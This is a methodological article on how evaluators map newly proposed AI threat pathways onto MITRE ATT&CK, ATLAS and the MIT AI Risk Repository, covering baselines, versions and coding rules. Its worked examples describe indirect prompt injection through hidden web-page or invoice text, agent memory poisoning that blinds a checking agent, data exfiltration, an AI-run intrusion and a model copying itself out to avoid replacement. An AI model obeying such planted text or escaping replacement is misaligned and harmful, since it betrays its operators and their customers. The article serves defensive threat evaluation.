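# Mapping newly proposed AI threats to MITRE ATT&amp;CK, ATLAS and the MIT AI Risk Repository

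## What the mapping is for and what the three catalogues contain

Threat discovery, in AI safety and security, means any structured method of listing ways AI could lead to harm, such as a workshop, expert elicitation (structured questioning of specialists), a red-teaming exercise in which people play the attacker, or a language model that writes scenarios on request. Each item on the list is a pathway: who or what starts it, the steps that follow, and the resulting harm. Mapping comes after discovery, when an evaluator compares every pathway with published threat catalogues and reports which pathways the catalogues already contain.

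Suppose a method returns 200 pathways. Many will restate known attacks in new wording, and a few may describe something nobody has published. A reader can't tell which are new just by reading the list, because the three catalogues most relevant to AI contain about 2,600 techniques, sub-techniques and risks between them. Without comparing the pathways to these catalogues, we could judge the method only by how many pathways it returns, and a language model can easily produce a long list.

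In one such pathway, an attacker plants an instruction in a document, and a company's AI assistant stores the instruction in its long-term memory. Weeks later the assistant acts on it and emails customer records to an outside address, and some customers suffer identity theft. Whether this pathway counts as known depends on which catalogue the evaluator checks and what they accept as a match.

In outline, the work goes like this:

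1. Fix the baseline, meaning the catalogue or set of catalogues to compare against, in a stated version.
2. Split each pathway into parts that a catalogue could plausibly contain, such as an attack step, a cause or a harm.
3. Match the parts by written rules (the codebook) and give each pathway one of three results: covered, partly covered or uncovered.
4. Have a second coder repeat the matching independently, and measure how far the two agree.
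5. Examine the remainder, the set of uncovered pathways, to find out which are new, which lie outside the catalogue's scope and which the coders simply misread.

In mapping, "coverage" means the share of pathways that the catalogue contains. In computer security, it usually means the share of a catalogue's techniques that a defender can detect, and Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) warned in *MITRE ATT&CK®* that full coverage of that kind is unrealistic.

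### ATT&CK

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, created ATT&CK in 2013 for an internal project in which one team imitated known intruders on a monitored part of MITRE's own network while another tried to catch them. Both teams needed a common list of what intruders do. MITRE published the list in 2015 with 96 techniques. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 release has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for enterprise networks, with smaller sets for mobile devices and industrial control systems.

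A tactic is the attacker's goal at one stage, such as stealing passwords. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as OS Credential Dumping, in which the intruder copies login details out of the operating system. A sub-technique is a more specific form of a technique, such as reading those details from the memory of LSASS, the Windows process that handles logins. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines procedures, the next level down, as the specific ways attackers have carried out a technique. One of its examples combines three separate behaviours in the catalogue: an attacker uses PowerShell, a Windows scripting tool, to inject code into the LSASS process and collect the passwords.

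ATT&CK accepts only behaviour that real adversaries have shown in real operations, according to MITRE's *Contribute*. MITRE rejects hypothetical techniques, laboratory proofs of concept and anything that only red teams have done. People who propose a technique must cite evidence that adversaries used it, name the closest existing entries and explain how it differs from them. MITRE will not add a technique if an existing one already describes the behaviour.

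The rule used to be looser. In the March 2020 revision of their design paper, Strom and colleagues let editors include techniques that offensive researchers had published but nobody had reported in the wild, reasoning that adversaries tend to adopt such work. MITRE still lists public research on new techniques among its sources. An evaluator therefore can't assume that every older entry rests on an observed attack.

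Absence from ATT&CK is weak evidence that a pathway is new. Several conference papers may have described the pathway in detail before anyone has caught an intruder using it. Someone may also have caught an intruder and not disclosed it, as Strom and colleagues note that the vast majority of the incidents defenders discover never become public. A pathway can also be absent because it is out of scope. ATT&CK covers outsiders who break into computer networks and operate inside them. It does not cover disinformation campaigns, which a separate group, the Credibility Coalition, has modeled using ATT&CK's method.

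In ATT&CK, Strom and colleagues fold a new behaviour into an existing technique when attackers carry it out, and defenders counter it, in much the same way. This suits people who build defences, but for threat discovery it means that two pathways with very different victims can map to the same technique. ATT&CK does distinguish behaviours by the attacker's purpose, but only the immediate one. For example, deleting files to avoid detection and deleting files to destroy them are separate techniques under separate tactics.

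### ATLAS

ATLAS, short for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems, applies ATT&CK's scheme of tactics and techniques to attacks on AI systems. MITRE runs it as a complement to ATT&CK, with broader criteria for inclusion. It draws on observed attacks and on realistic demonstrations by AI red teams and security groups (MITRE, 2023). One observed attack targeted a facial recognition system used by a foreign tax authority and caused losses of more than $77 million. By August 2026 the catalogue held 16 tactics, 101 techniques and 77 sub-techniques, according to *What is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide by the security company Expel.

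Since September 2025 the ATLAS data has also graded the evidence behind techniques. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three levels of maturity:

- *Feasible*: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated*: it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system.
- *Realized*: a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

The website now has a filter for this grading (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*). An evaluator who uses it to keep only the realized techniques gets a baseline close to ATT&CK's admission rule, while the full list also includes techniques that have never been used outside a laboratory. The same pathway can therefore be uncovered against the narrow baseline and covered against the full one, even if the coder's judgement does not change.

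ATLAS covers most of the steps in the poisoned assistant attack. In the September 2025 release, MITRE added AI Agent Context Poisoning, which has a sub-technique for memory, and Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation, which fits an assistant that leaks data through its email tool.

ATT&CK and ATLAS differ roughly by the role AI plays in an attack. ATLAS is the natural place to look when AI is the target. When an attacker uses AI to break into an ordinary network, the steps are mostly familiar intrusion steps, which ATT&CK describes. ATT&CK's October 2026 release includes an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure, and in June 2026 *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) mapped a year's worth of real AI-enabled attacks to ATT&CK. Those attacks had already happened, so they could at least have met ATT&CK's test of evidence. Most threats that a discovery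 method proposes have not happened, and a catalogue of observed behaviour will leave much of what it proposes uncovered for that reason alone.

### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The third catalogue, the MIT AI Risk Repository, is a public database in which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and partner institutions collect risks from existing frameworks. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) count 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks and sort them using two taxonomies.

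The MIT AI Risk Repository includes risks that appear in accepted documents, without requiring evidence that the harm has ever occurred. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, which has data up to March 2025, accepted documents that mainly propose a new framework or other structured classification of AI risks across several locations and industries. They excluded book chapters, theses, documents in languages other than English, and documents about a single sector, a single kind of risk or a very specific AI tool. From each accepted document, they copied the risk categories and subcategories as its authors had presented them, with page numbers.

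These rules make the repository broad and, in places, shallow. A paper on ten ways a hiring algorithm can discriminate would fail the test on two counts, and the database may contain only a general line about unfair treatment from another framework. It can also lack pathways that specialists have known about for years.

The Causal Taxonomy classifies how a risk comes about by three factors. *Entity* is whether a human or an AI causes the risk. *Intent* is whether it is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. *Timing* is whether it occurs before or after deployment. Each factor has an "other" option for risks that are ambiguous or vaguely described in the source. Coders chose it for 20% of risks on entity, 31% on intent and 25% on timing.

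The Domain Taxonomy sorts risks by subject into 7 domains and 24 subdomains. Slattery and colleagues reported the shares below when the database held 1,612 risks from 65 documents.

| Domain | Subdomains | Share of risks |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation; exposure to toxic content; unequal performance across groups | 15% |
| Privacy and security | Compromise of privacy; AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | 12% |
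| Misinformation | False or misleading information; pollution of the information ecosystem | 4% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale; cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm; fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 16% |
| Human-computer interaction | Overreliance and unsafe use; loss of human agency and autonomy | 7% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | Power centralization; inequality and declining job quality; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm | 19% |
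| AI system safety, failures and limitations | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks | 26% |

The team acknowledges that the domains overlap. AI-generated disinformation, for example, could fit under misinformation or malicious actors. Coders filed each risk only in the category they judged most relevant, so someone who checks one plausible heading can miss a match under another. The paper numbers cyberattacks 4.2 and fraud 4.3, but these numbers are swapped on the repository's web page, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, so it is safer to record category names than numbers.

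### What attackers do and what may go wrong

ATT&CK and ATLAS list actions by an adversary, while the MIT AI Risk Repository lists risks, whether intended or not. Slattery and colleagues found about as many unintentional risks in the repository (35%) as intentional ones (34%).

Suppose a hospital's triage model works worse for one group of patients, so that some of them wait too long for treatment. ATT&CK and ATLAS would not cover this case because it involves no attacker. It would still be wrong to call it new, because the repository has a subdomain for unequal performance across groups, and 17% of the documents behind the 2025 figures discuss it. The repository has a gap too, because its definition of the subdomain for AI-enabled cyberattacks does not describe what an intruder would do once inside a network.

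The catalogues cover different parts of the poisoned assistant attack. ATLAS has entries for the middle steps, and the repository covers the end, since its definition of compromised privacy mentions both the leaking of sensitive data and identity theft. A coder could find every step in at least one catalogue even if no catalogue contained the whole chain, so the codebook has to specify beforehand how to code such a case.

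### Entries and categories

An entry is one record in a catalogue, such as a technique with its description or a risk with its source and page number. A category is a heading that the editors use to group entries. A pathway can match one without matching the other, so a coverage figure is hard to interpret unless the evaluator states whether it counts matches to entries or to categories.

A proposed threat can easily match a category without matching any entry in it. For example, if the purchasing agents of several hospitals reacted to one another's orders until they caused a drug shortage, the pathway would fit the subdomain for multi-agent risks, whose definition includes cascading failures. It would fit even if none of the 1,725 records described anything similar. AI welfare and rights is a more extreme case, because the category covers any pathway about the mistreatment of possibly sentient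 systems but contained fewer than 1% of the 1,612 risks in the 2025 data, or at most 16 records.

Slattery and colleagues could code 1,390 of those 1,612 risks by the Causal Taxonomy. They discarded 87 that did not meet their definition of a risk, and the other 135 were described in too little detail to judge entity, intent or timing. Those 135 were still recorded, but an evaluator who searches only by causal category will not find them.

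In ATT&CK the line between a record and a heading is less clear, because a technique has its own description and also groups sub-techniques and procedures. SQL injection, an old and very common attack in which the intruder enters database commands into a web form, had no technique of its own at the time of the design paper. Strom and colleagues used it as a worked example. They judged it a variation on exploiting vulnerable internet-facing software and decided to describe it inside the technique Exploit Public-Facing Application. A coder who searched only technique names would have found no match and wrongly reported SQL injection as new.

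Even a match with an entry can give little information about a threat, because the repository's records are categories from other people's frameworks and can be broad. One record is just "Privacy risks", and matching the poisoned assistant to that record is no more informative than matching it to a domain.

### Known ground called new, and new ground called known

Coders can mistake a known threat for a new one or a new threat for a known one, and the field's vocabulary makes both errors more likely. Slattery and colleagues observe in their 2026 article that writers on AI risk use different words for identical concerns and the same word for different problems. The first practice makes real matches easy to miss, and the second suggests matches that don't exist.

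The reported coverage percentage can be close to the true one even when coders make both kinds of error. Suppose, for illustration, that 150 of the 200 pathways are known and 50 are new, ignoring partial coverage. If coders miss 10% of the known pathways, 15 of them end up in the remainder. If they also mark 20% of the new pathways as covered, 10 of those are left out of the remainder. The evaluator then reports 145 of 200 covered, or 72.5%, when the true figure is 75%. The errors nearly cancel in the percentage, but 15 of the 55 pathways in the remainder are already known, and a fifth of the new pathways are missing from it.

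A familiar pathway wrongly left in the remainder wastes an analyst's time and makes the discovery method look better than it is, but people read the remainder, and a specialist will probably recognise it. A new pathway wrongly marked as covered tends to stay that way, because few teams recheck the covered ones. Missing a new pathway is therefore the worse mistake for a team looking for overlooked dangers, though false novelty may matter more to a buyer comparing two discovery tools by their claimed novelty. Requiring a close match in the codebook will lead to more familiar pathways being labelled new, and allowing a loose match will lead to more new ones being labelled covered, so the evaluator has to decide before coding starts which mistake would do more harm.

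## Choosing the baseline list and fixing its version

If two evaluators code the same 200 pathways about faulty hospital software, the one using ATT&CK will report nearly all of them as uncovered, while the one using the MIT AI Risk Repository may report nearly all of them as covered, without either making a mistake. To choose a baseline, an evaluator has to decide which kinds of threat it should contain, how much evidence an entry needs, how detailed the entries should be, and whether to use one catalogue or several. The evaluator also has to name a version, because MITRE and the MIT team keep revising their catalogues.

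### Scope

ATT&CK lists only what attackers do, and the repository's data can be used to estimate roughly how many pathways this excludes. Slattery and colleagues classified the repository's risks by who causes them, whether intentionally, and when. About 23% were risks that humans cause intentionally (18% after deployment, 2% before it and 3% with no clear timing). If a discovery method returned pathways in those proportions, an evaluator could expect to find only about a quarter of them in ATT&CK, even if all were already well known.

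The real ceiling could be higher, because some of the ambiguous risks filed under "other" are probably attacks. It could also be lower, because a person who causes harm on purpose isn't always an intruder. For example, a landlord might knowingly use a biased model to screen tenants.

About 8% of the risks are caused intentionally by an AI system. Suppose a model copies itself to an outside server to avoid being replaced. Its steps could look just like an intruder's, but the model was already running inside the network with its owner's permission. The codebook has to specify whether an AI system can count as the attacker, or two coders will code this pathway differently.

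The repository's limits are harder to notice because the MIT team excluded documents rather than threats. A threat described only in excluded documents is missing from the repository.

| Documents the team excluded | A pathway the repository may therefore lack |
|---|---|
| About one industry | A radiology model misreads images from one brand of scanner |
| About one location | A benefits system rejects people because of how one country records surnames |
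| About one kind of risk | A specialised form of unfair treatment in loan pricing |
| About one AI tool | A fault peculiar to a single image generator |
| In languages other than English | A risk that only Korean or Brazilian researchers have described |

The team left out non-English documents because it lacked the resources to find and translate them. It also left out commentaries, documents that only discuss other people's frameworks, and documents about the consequences of AI that name no specific risks.

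Some documents are missing because nobody on the team read them. The original search in April 2024 returned 17,288 documents, which the team ranked by likely relevance using software. They stopped after screening 7,945, when the software was no longer finding relevant ones, and 43 documents qualified. Over the following months people recommended another 44, and half of those qualified. The first search had probably missed some of these, though others may have been too recent for it to find.

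An evaluator who collected pathways from radiologists should therefore add a catalogue of medical AI risks to the baseline. Otherwise much of the remainder may consist of problems that any radiologist could have named.

### Evidence

ATT&CK leaves out most threats that nobody has yet observed. With ATLAS, the evaluator can choose the evidence threshold, because MITRE's data file records each technique's maturity (feasible, demonstrated or realized).

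Coders only need to match each pathway to the full list once, and can then look up the maturity of the matched technique. The report can then separate pathways that match techniques attackers have used from those that match techniques researchers have only made work in a laboratory. That difference will matter to a security team deciding what to defend against this month. The full list is the better baseline for judging whether a discovery method found anything new, because a published laboratory attack is already known.

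A maturity level describes a single technique, not a whole pathway. Three realized techniques may never have been used in sequence, so an evaluator shouldn't report the whole pathway as realized. A technique's level should also rise to realized when an attacker first uses it outside the laboratory. A baseline limited to realized techniques then grows even though MITRE has added no new entry.

### Level of detail

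An evaluator can code a threat against the MIT repository's 7 domains, 24 subdomains or 1,725 entries. Only a match with an entry can show that somebody has already described the threat, because the subdomains are too broad. The one for fraud, scams and targeted manipulation covers both a criminal who clones a head teacher's voice to collect money for an invented school trip and a pupil who plagiarises homework.

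Categories are still useful for measuring breadth. The frameworks in the 2025 data mentioned 8 of the 24 subdomains on average, and the broadest mentioned 19. An evaluator can count the subdomains in a discovery method's output in the same way and see which ones it missed. The count can't show whether the pathways within a subdomain are new.

Neither the Domain Taxonomy nor the Causal Taxonomy covers every record in the database. Slattery and colleagues could classify 87% of the risks in the 2025 version by domain (1,409 of 1,612) and 86% by cause. That leaves 203 records without a domain. If these include the 87 records that the team discarded as non-risks, then 116 actual risks have no domain. Coders should therefore search the text of the whole database and use the categories only as a guide.

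A more detailed list doesn't help when the new part of a pathway is how its steps fit together. Guru and colleagues at Anthropic studied 832 accounts the company had banned for malicious cyber activity. They recorded 13,873 actions and matched every one to ATT&CK. One actor ran an espionage campaign, which Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, using an AI agent set up to carry out most of the intrusion on its own. The actor received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk actors. ATT&CK had no entry for an AI agent that chains the stages of an attack together without a human.

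The perfect match rate is less impressive than it sounds because Guru and colleagues chose accounts with enough detail to map to ATT&CK. They also extracted the actions as tactics, techniques and procedures, which are ATT&CK's own units, so anything that didn't take that form had little chance of being counted as unmatched.

CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, takes a different view of similar attacks in its alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). It says that tools that let AI agents automate intrusions make attacks faster and let attackers reach more organisations, but do not change the techniques attackers use or the weaknesses they target. The two accounts agree that the individual steps are familiar but differ over how much the automation matters. This is partly because CISA is telling defenders that their usual protections still apply,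 while Guru and colleagues want to identify the most dangerous actors. An evaluator who uses ATT&CK alone will tend to mark an AI-run intrusion as covered, which is reasonable for CISA's purpose but misleading if the discovery method's finding was the autonomy.

### One catalogue or several

Even two lists about the security of AI systems can differ a good deal. Ogbanufe and Agrawal (2026), in *Governing AI Threats Through Adversarial Threat Frameworks*, compared ATLAS with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a short list of priority weaknesses in software built on language models. OWASP is a non-profit organisation that works on software security. They took 52 ATLAS case studies, which describe particular attacks or demonstrations, and coded them using the OWASP categories. The two lists aligned substantially but unevenly, and they found three kinds of gap:

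- Some OWASP categories rarely appeared in the ATLAS cases.
- Some vulnerabilities were specific to one modality, meaning one kind of data, such as images or sound.
- OWASP did not capture what adversaries do to prepare an attack.

The last gap arises because the lists have different purposes. OWASP lists weaknesses in an application, so it doesn't cover an attacker who trains a copy of the victim's model to practise on before touching the application. ATLAS has a tactic for such preparation, called Resource Development. A discovery method that was good at finding preparation steps would therefore look very original compared with OWASP, but much less so compared with ATLAS. The study can't show how often this would happen with proposed threats, because its cases came from a catalogue and not from a discovery method.

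Many practitioners already combine catalogues. *LLM Threat Atlas* (2026), a report by the security company Intrinsec on threats to corporate language-model systems, maps threats to both ATLAS and ATT&CK, using ATLAS for techniques specific to AI. The two fit together easily because MITRE based ATLAS on ATT&CK. When it launched ATLAS in June 2021, MITRE (2021) imported 14 of the 16 tactics and several techniques from ATT&CK. The ATLAS data file gives the matching ATT&CK identifier for the Reconnaissance tactic, and an evaluator can use such references to avoid counting the same entry twice.

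A wider baseline leaves fewer known pathways in the unmatched remainder, but it also gives coders more chances to accept a poor match. The earlier example had 150 known pathways and 50 new ones. We assume here that one catalogue contains 90 of the known pathways and that three catalogues together contain 135. We also assume that coders wrongly match 4% of the new pathways to something in each catalogue, and that these errors are independent.

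| | One catalogue | Three catalogues |
|---|---|---|
| Known pathways left in the remainder | 60 | 15 |
| New pathways wrongly marked as covered | 2 | 6 |
| New pathways left in the remainder | 48 | 44 |
| Share of the remainder that is new | 44% | 75% |

Most teams would accept the wider baseline here, since it removes 45 false claims of novelty and hides only 4 more new pathways. But if coders match loosely and the error rate is 15% for each catalogue, it hides about 19 of the 50 new pathways, while the narrower one hides 7 or 8. That is bad for a team looking for overlooked dangers. The extra loss would probably be smaller in practice, because errors are unlikely to be independent. A coder who accepts weak matches in one catalogue will probably accept them for the same pathways in the next.

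A broad baseline makes sense when the matching rules are strict and coders match pathways to entries instead of categories. The coders should also record which catalogue supplied each match. An analyst can then recheck the pathways whose only match is a broad repository record such as "Privacy risks", where loose matches are most likely. Recording the source also lets the evaluator publish a figure for each catalogue alongside the combined one, with almost no extra work.

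### How the catalogues change

MITRE's *Version History* lists a major ATT&CK release every April and October since 2021. Cunningham and Dotter reported that ATLAS moved to monthly releases in 2026. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *December 2025 Update* (2025) lists four versions of the repository released since August 2024. The table also includes an ATLAS count for November 2025 from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security company Vectra AI.

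| Catalogue | Date | Version | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK (enterprise) | April 2026 | v19 | 15 tactics, 222 techniques, 475 sub-techniques |
| | October 2026 | v20 | 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques |
| ATLAS | June 2021 | data v2.0.0 | 16 tactics, 30 techniques, 17 sub-techniques |
| | September 2025 | data v5.0.0 | 15 tactics, 66 techniques, 46 sub-techniques |
| | November 2025 | v5.1.0 | 16 tactics, 84 techniques |
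| | August 2026 | not stated | 16 tactics, 101 techniques, 77 sub-techniques |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | August 2024 | 1 | about 770 risk categories from 43 frameworks |
| | December 2024 | 2 | about 300 more, from 13 more frameworks |
| | April 2025 | 3 | 1,612 risks from 65 frameworks |
| | December 2025 | 4 | 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks |

ATLAS has changed the most. Its total number of techniques and sub-techniques rose 59%, from 112 in September 2025 to 178 in August 2026. The 2025 figures come from MITRE, and the 2026 figures come from Expel, which cites MITRE. ATLAS has monthly releases, so the total has probably changed since August. An evaluator should count the entries in the data file they use rather than copy a total from a web page.

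Subtracting one published total of the MIT AI Risk Repository from another doesn't reliably show how many entries are new. The December 2025 announcement gives the new total as over 1,700 risks, but a standard description further down the same page still gives it as over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks. The announcement also gives the number of new categories as about 200, while the published totals rose by only 113, from 1,612 to 1,725. The newer total may leave out the 87 records that the team had discarded as not being risks, since 1,612 minus 87 plus 200 is 1,725.

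Reorganisation can cause as much trouble as growth. In v19, MITRE split the enterprise catalogue's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment. According to Hermes Codex, an unofficial analysis of the release, MITRE also merged the technique Impair Defenses (T1562) into a new technique, Disable or Modify Tools (T1685). Guru and colleagues published in June 2026, five weeks after v19 came out, but they had mapped their data to v18. Defense Evasion was the largest tactic in their data, used by 84% of the actors, and about 55% had used T1562. Neither label was in the current enterprise catalogue when the results appeared. The findings still stand, because Guru and colleagues named the version they used and anyone can look it up. Without the version number, a reader comparing them with a newer study might have concluded that attackers had stopped evading defences.

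In the same release, MITRE revoked nine techniques for industrial control systems, meaning it replaced them with other entries. Default Credentials, for instance, became a sub-technique of Insecure Credentials. A program that checks old codes against the new list would find no match for any of the nine, although the list still covers the behaviour under another name.

Entries can also disappear and come back. In v20, MITRE restored a technique for mobile devices called Deliver Malicious Application via Other Means, which had last appeared in v11. From October 2022 to October 2026, an evaluator using the version current at the time could have reported this kind of pathway as uncovered, even though MITRE had already published an entry for it. An evaluator who wants to judge novelty should keep retired entries in the baseline and mark them as retired.

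### A pathway that changes from uncovered to covered

An attacker hides an instruction in white text on a web page. A company's AI assistant opens the page while researching a supplier, follows the instruction and sends the company's customer list to the attacker. Security researchers call the hidden instruction an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker reaches the assistant through material it reads rather than by typing to it.

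Suppose the codebook accepts a match only if the entry describes an AI system carrying out the step. *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, an independent study guide by Rees, lists Indirect Prompt Injection as T1698 and labels it new in v20. *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加*, a Japanese news report on the release (三村, 2026), also lists the theft of information through AI agents among the additions.

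| Step | ATT&CK v19, April 2026 | ATT&CK v20, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant follows a hidden instruction | No match | Indirect Prompt Injection |
| The assistant sends out the customer list | No match specific to AI agents | New entry for theft through AI agents |
| Result | Uncovered | Covered |

An evaluator using the same discovery method and codebook would have coded this pathway as uncovered on 12 October 2026 and as covered two days later, although researchers had been writing about prompt injection for years. A less strict codebook would have made the change smaller by counting the pathway as partly covered under v19, because ATT&CK already had general techniques for sending stolen data out of a network.

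The choice of catalogue also matters here. By September 2025, ATLAS listed techniques for both prompt injection and theft through an agent's tools, so it covered this pathway more than a year before ATT&CK did.

The version of the repository can also change a result. Version 4, released in December 2025, added a framework on embodied AI (AI that acts through robots and other physical machines) and another on AI systems that carry out scientific research. A pathway about a laboratory robot that mixes dangerous chemicals is therefore more likely to match an entry in version 4 than in version 3.

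### Fixing the version and recoding

The evaluator should fix the baseline before discovery begins, state it in the report, and recode the pathways against the latest versions before publishing.

Fixing the baseline early stops the evaluator from trying several and keeping the one that gives the most favorable figure. It also ensures that two discovery methods are tested against the same list, even in different months. If the baseline has to change later, the evaluator can report the change and explain it. The MIT team did this with its own rules. After registering its plan in April 2024, it added two reasons for excluding documents and named both in the paper.

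With a fixed baseline, a discovery tool that uses a language model may have had access to a newer version of the catalogue than the evaluator's, through training or a web search. If the baseline is ATT&CK v19 and the tool's training data includes v20, the tool can repeat the entry on indirect prompt injection and get credit for a discovery. Recoding against the latest version removes that credit.

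A useful baseline statement is as specific as "ATT&CK Enterprise v19.2, ATLAS data v5.0.0 and MIT AI Risk Repository version 4, recoded against ATT&CK Enterprise v20.1 on 1 December 2026." The word "Enterprise" is needed because ATT&CK's mobile and industrial collections are separate. For ATLAS, the evaluator should give the data version, because the website and the data have used different version numbers. In September 2025, the website was at v4.6.0 and the data was at v5.0.0.

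MITRE publishes a machine-readable list of changes with each ATT&CK release. The type of change determines which pathways need to be reviewed again, so recoding doesn't have to mean starting over.

| Change in the catalogue | Pathways to recode |
|---|---|
| New or restored entry | All uncovered and partly covered pathways |
| Major revision of an entry | Those matched to the entry, plus all uncovered and partly covered ones |
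| Entry replaced by another | Those matched to the old entry, starting with its replacement |
| Entry retired without a replacement | None for judging novelty, but mark the match as retired |
| Small correction, such as a typo | None |

Minor releases usually need little work. MITRE's *August 2026 Enterprise Updates* (2026), the change file for v19.2, lists six techniques and sub-techniques, all with small corrections. By contrast, v20 added five techniques and four sub-techniques to the enterprise catalogue. An evaluator with 60 uncovered pathways would need to compare each of them with these nine new entries and any entries with major revisions. MITRE's *ATLAS* page on GitHub includes a copy of ATT&CK Sync, a project that helps organisations carry ATT&CK updates into their own systems.

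The report should give results for both the fixed baseline and the latest version. Suppose 60 of 200 pathways have no match in the baseline, and 52 still have none after recoding against the latest version. The other 8 describe threats that entered the catalogues during the project. The method may have found these threats before MITRE published them, but it may also have drawn on news reports, since ATT&CK's entries usually rest on attacks that have already happened. The evaluator should credit the method with these 8 only if it produced them before the release and had no access to earlier reports of the attacks.

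## Splitting a pathway into parts and judging each match

After fixing the baseline, the evaluator decides whether coders will compare it with the whole pathway, each step, or attributes such as the actor and the harm. This choice can determine whether a pathway looks familiar or new.

A company has an AI agent that pays its suppliers. A fraudster sends the agent an invoice with hidden text saying that a paper supplier has changed banks. The agent saves the fraudster's account number in a memory that it shares with the company's other agents. One of those agents checks every month that payments went to the right accounts, but it looks up the right accounts in the same memory, so it finds nothing wrong and the company pays the fraudster for months.

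### Whole pathways, steps and attributes

Coders who treat the fraud as a single item will struggle to find an entry for it in ATT&CK or ATLAS, because both list individual actions and no single action contains the whole fraud. The MIT repository has broader headings, and three of its subdomains fit: AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks, fraud, and multi-agent risks. A coder who picks only one, as the MIT team did, must drop the other two, and anyone who reads "fraud" in the results will not learn about the shared memory.

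Matches are easier to find if coders split the pathway into steps.

| Step | A possible match | Catalogue |
|---|---|---|
| The agent obeys text hidden in an invoice | Indirect Prompt Injection | ATT&CK v20 |
| The agent saves the false account number | AI Agent Context Poisoning, memory sub-technique | ATLAS |
| Other agents rely on the false record | Multi-agent risks | MIT repository (subdomain) |
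| The money goes to the fraudster | Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | MIT repository (subdomain) |

Every step has a code, but the same four codes could describe four unrelated incidents. The fraud lasts for months because the agent checking the payments uses the same memory as the agent making them, and the codes don't record that. If no entry in any of the three catalogues describes that arrangement, an evaluator who counted steps would still report the pathway as 100% covered.

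The share of covered steps also depends on how finely coders split a pathway. If one of the fraud's four steps is new, 75% are covered. If a coder splits the same fraud further, adding steps for receiving the email, opening the attachment, reading the invoice and queuing the payment, seven of eight steps are covered, or 88%. A discovery method that produces wordy descriptions would look less original than one that produces terse ones for this reason alone. Coders can limit this problem by starting a new step only when a different person or system acts, or when the immediate goal changes.

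Even if pathways are split consistently, counting covered steps can't replace counting fully covered pathways. If 40 pathways had five steps each and exactly one step in every pathway was new, 80% of the steps would be covered but no pathway would be fully covered.

The third option is to code attributes, which also works for harms that involve no attacker. Databases of AI incidents already do this. *AI Risk Ontologies for the EU AI Act Compliance* (Golpayegani, Pandit and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing schemes. One, called Goals, Methods and Failures, records what an AI system was for, which technologies it used and what went wrong technically. Another, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research group, links each harm to the AI system involved and to whoever suffered it.

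Four attributes are usually enough to describe a proposed threat: actor, means, target and harm. In the invoice fraud, the actor is an outside fraudster, the means is hidden text that corrupts a shared memory, the target is the company's payment system, and the harm is stolen money. This split makes it obvious that the actor, target and harm are ordinary, so a coder can concentrate on the means.

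Attributes can be too coarse to identify a specific risk. The MIT repository's Causal Taxonomy has three factors with three possible values each, counting "other", which gives 27 combinations. The 1,390 risks coded this way therefore average about 51 per combination. A pathway that matches one of those risks on all three factors may have nothing else in common with it.

Coders can also disagree about whose action an attribute describes, since the fraudster acts on purpose but the agent that sends the money does not. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that their causal categories simplify such cases, because many risks come from interactions between human decisions and AI behaviour. The codebook should therefore define "actor" as whoever starts the pathway, which here is the fraudster.

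It is probably safest to search by steps and attributes but judge the pathway as a whole. Coders can use the steps to find relevant entries in ATT&CK and ATLAS, and the causes and harms to find relevant entries in the MIT repository. They then review all the candidate entries together and decide once whether the baseline describes the pathway. This takes longer than coding each step separately, but it is the only one of these methods that can detect a new combination of old steps.

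### Keeping the connections between steps

Investigators of real intrusions have the same difficulty with lists of codes. Cunningham and Robbins (2026) point out in *Attack Flow* that a list of techniques doesn't show how an attacker's actions relate or what made the next step possible. The problem arises because defenders usually track one action at a time, although attackers usually combine several in sequence, as MITRE's *Attack Flow v3* (2022) describes.

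Attack Flow is MITRE's format for recording the sequence, with a drawing tool to go with it. The user places actions on a diagram, connects them, and adds the conditions that had to hold before the next action could work. Since version 4, released in July 2026, one diagram can combine techniques from ATT&CK, ATLAS and the MITRE Fight Fraud Framework, a separate catalogue of what fraudsters do. The invoice fraud could draw on all of them. As a flow, it would look roughly like this:

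1. Action: hidden text makes the agent accept a new account number.
2. Action: the agent saves the number in shared memory.
3. Condition: the agent that checks payments relies on the same memory.
4. Action: the paying agent sends money to the fraudster.
5. Condition: nobody compares the account number with a record kept elsewhere.

A catalogue of techniques has codes for the actions but not for the conditions, which in this case determine how bad the outcome is. If the checking agent had its own list of suppliers' accounts, the same three actions would lead to one month of wrong payments instead of many, but the list of techniques would be the same.

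An evaluator can therefore ask discovery teams to submit pathways as flows, or at least to write down the conditions. The tool also helps fix the baseline, because it warns users when they add a technique from a framework they haven't selected.

MITRE built Attack Flow to help defenders understand incidents, though, and it has no rule for deciding when two flows match. MITRE publishes example flows based on well-known attacks such as NotPetya, the destructive malware of 2017. A similar sequence among them would be good evidence that a pathway is known, but the absence of one would be weak evidence that the pathway is new, because the collection includes only attacks that somebody has publicly reported and then drawn as flows.

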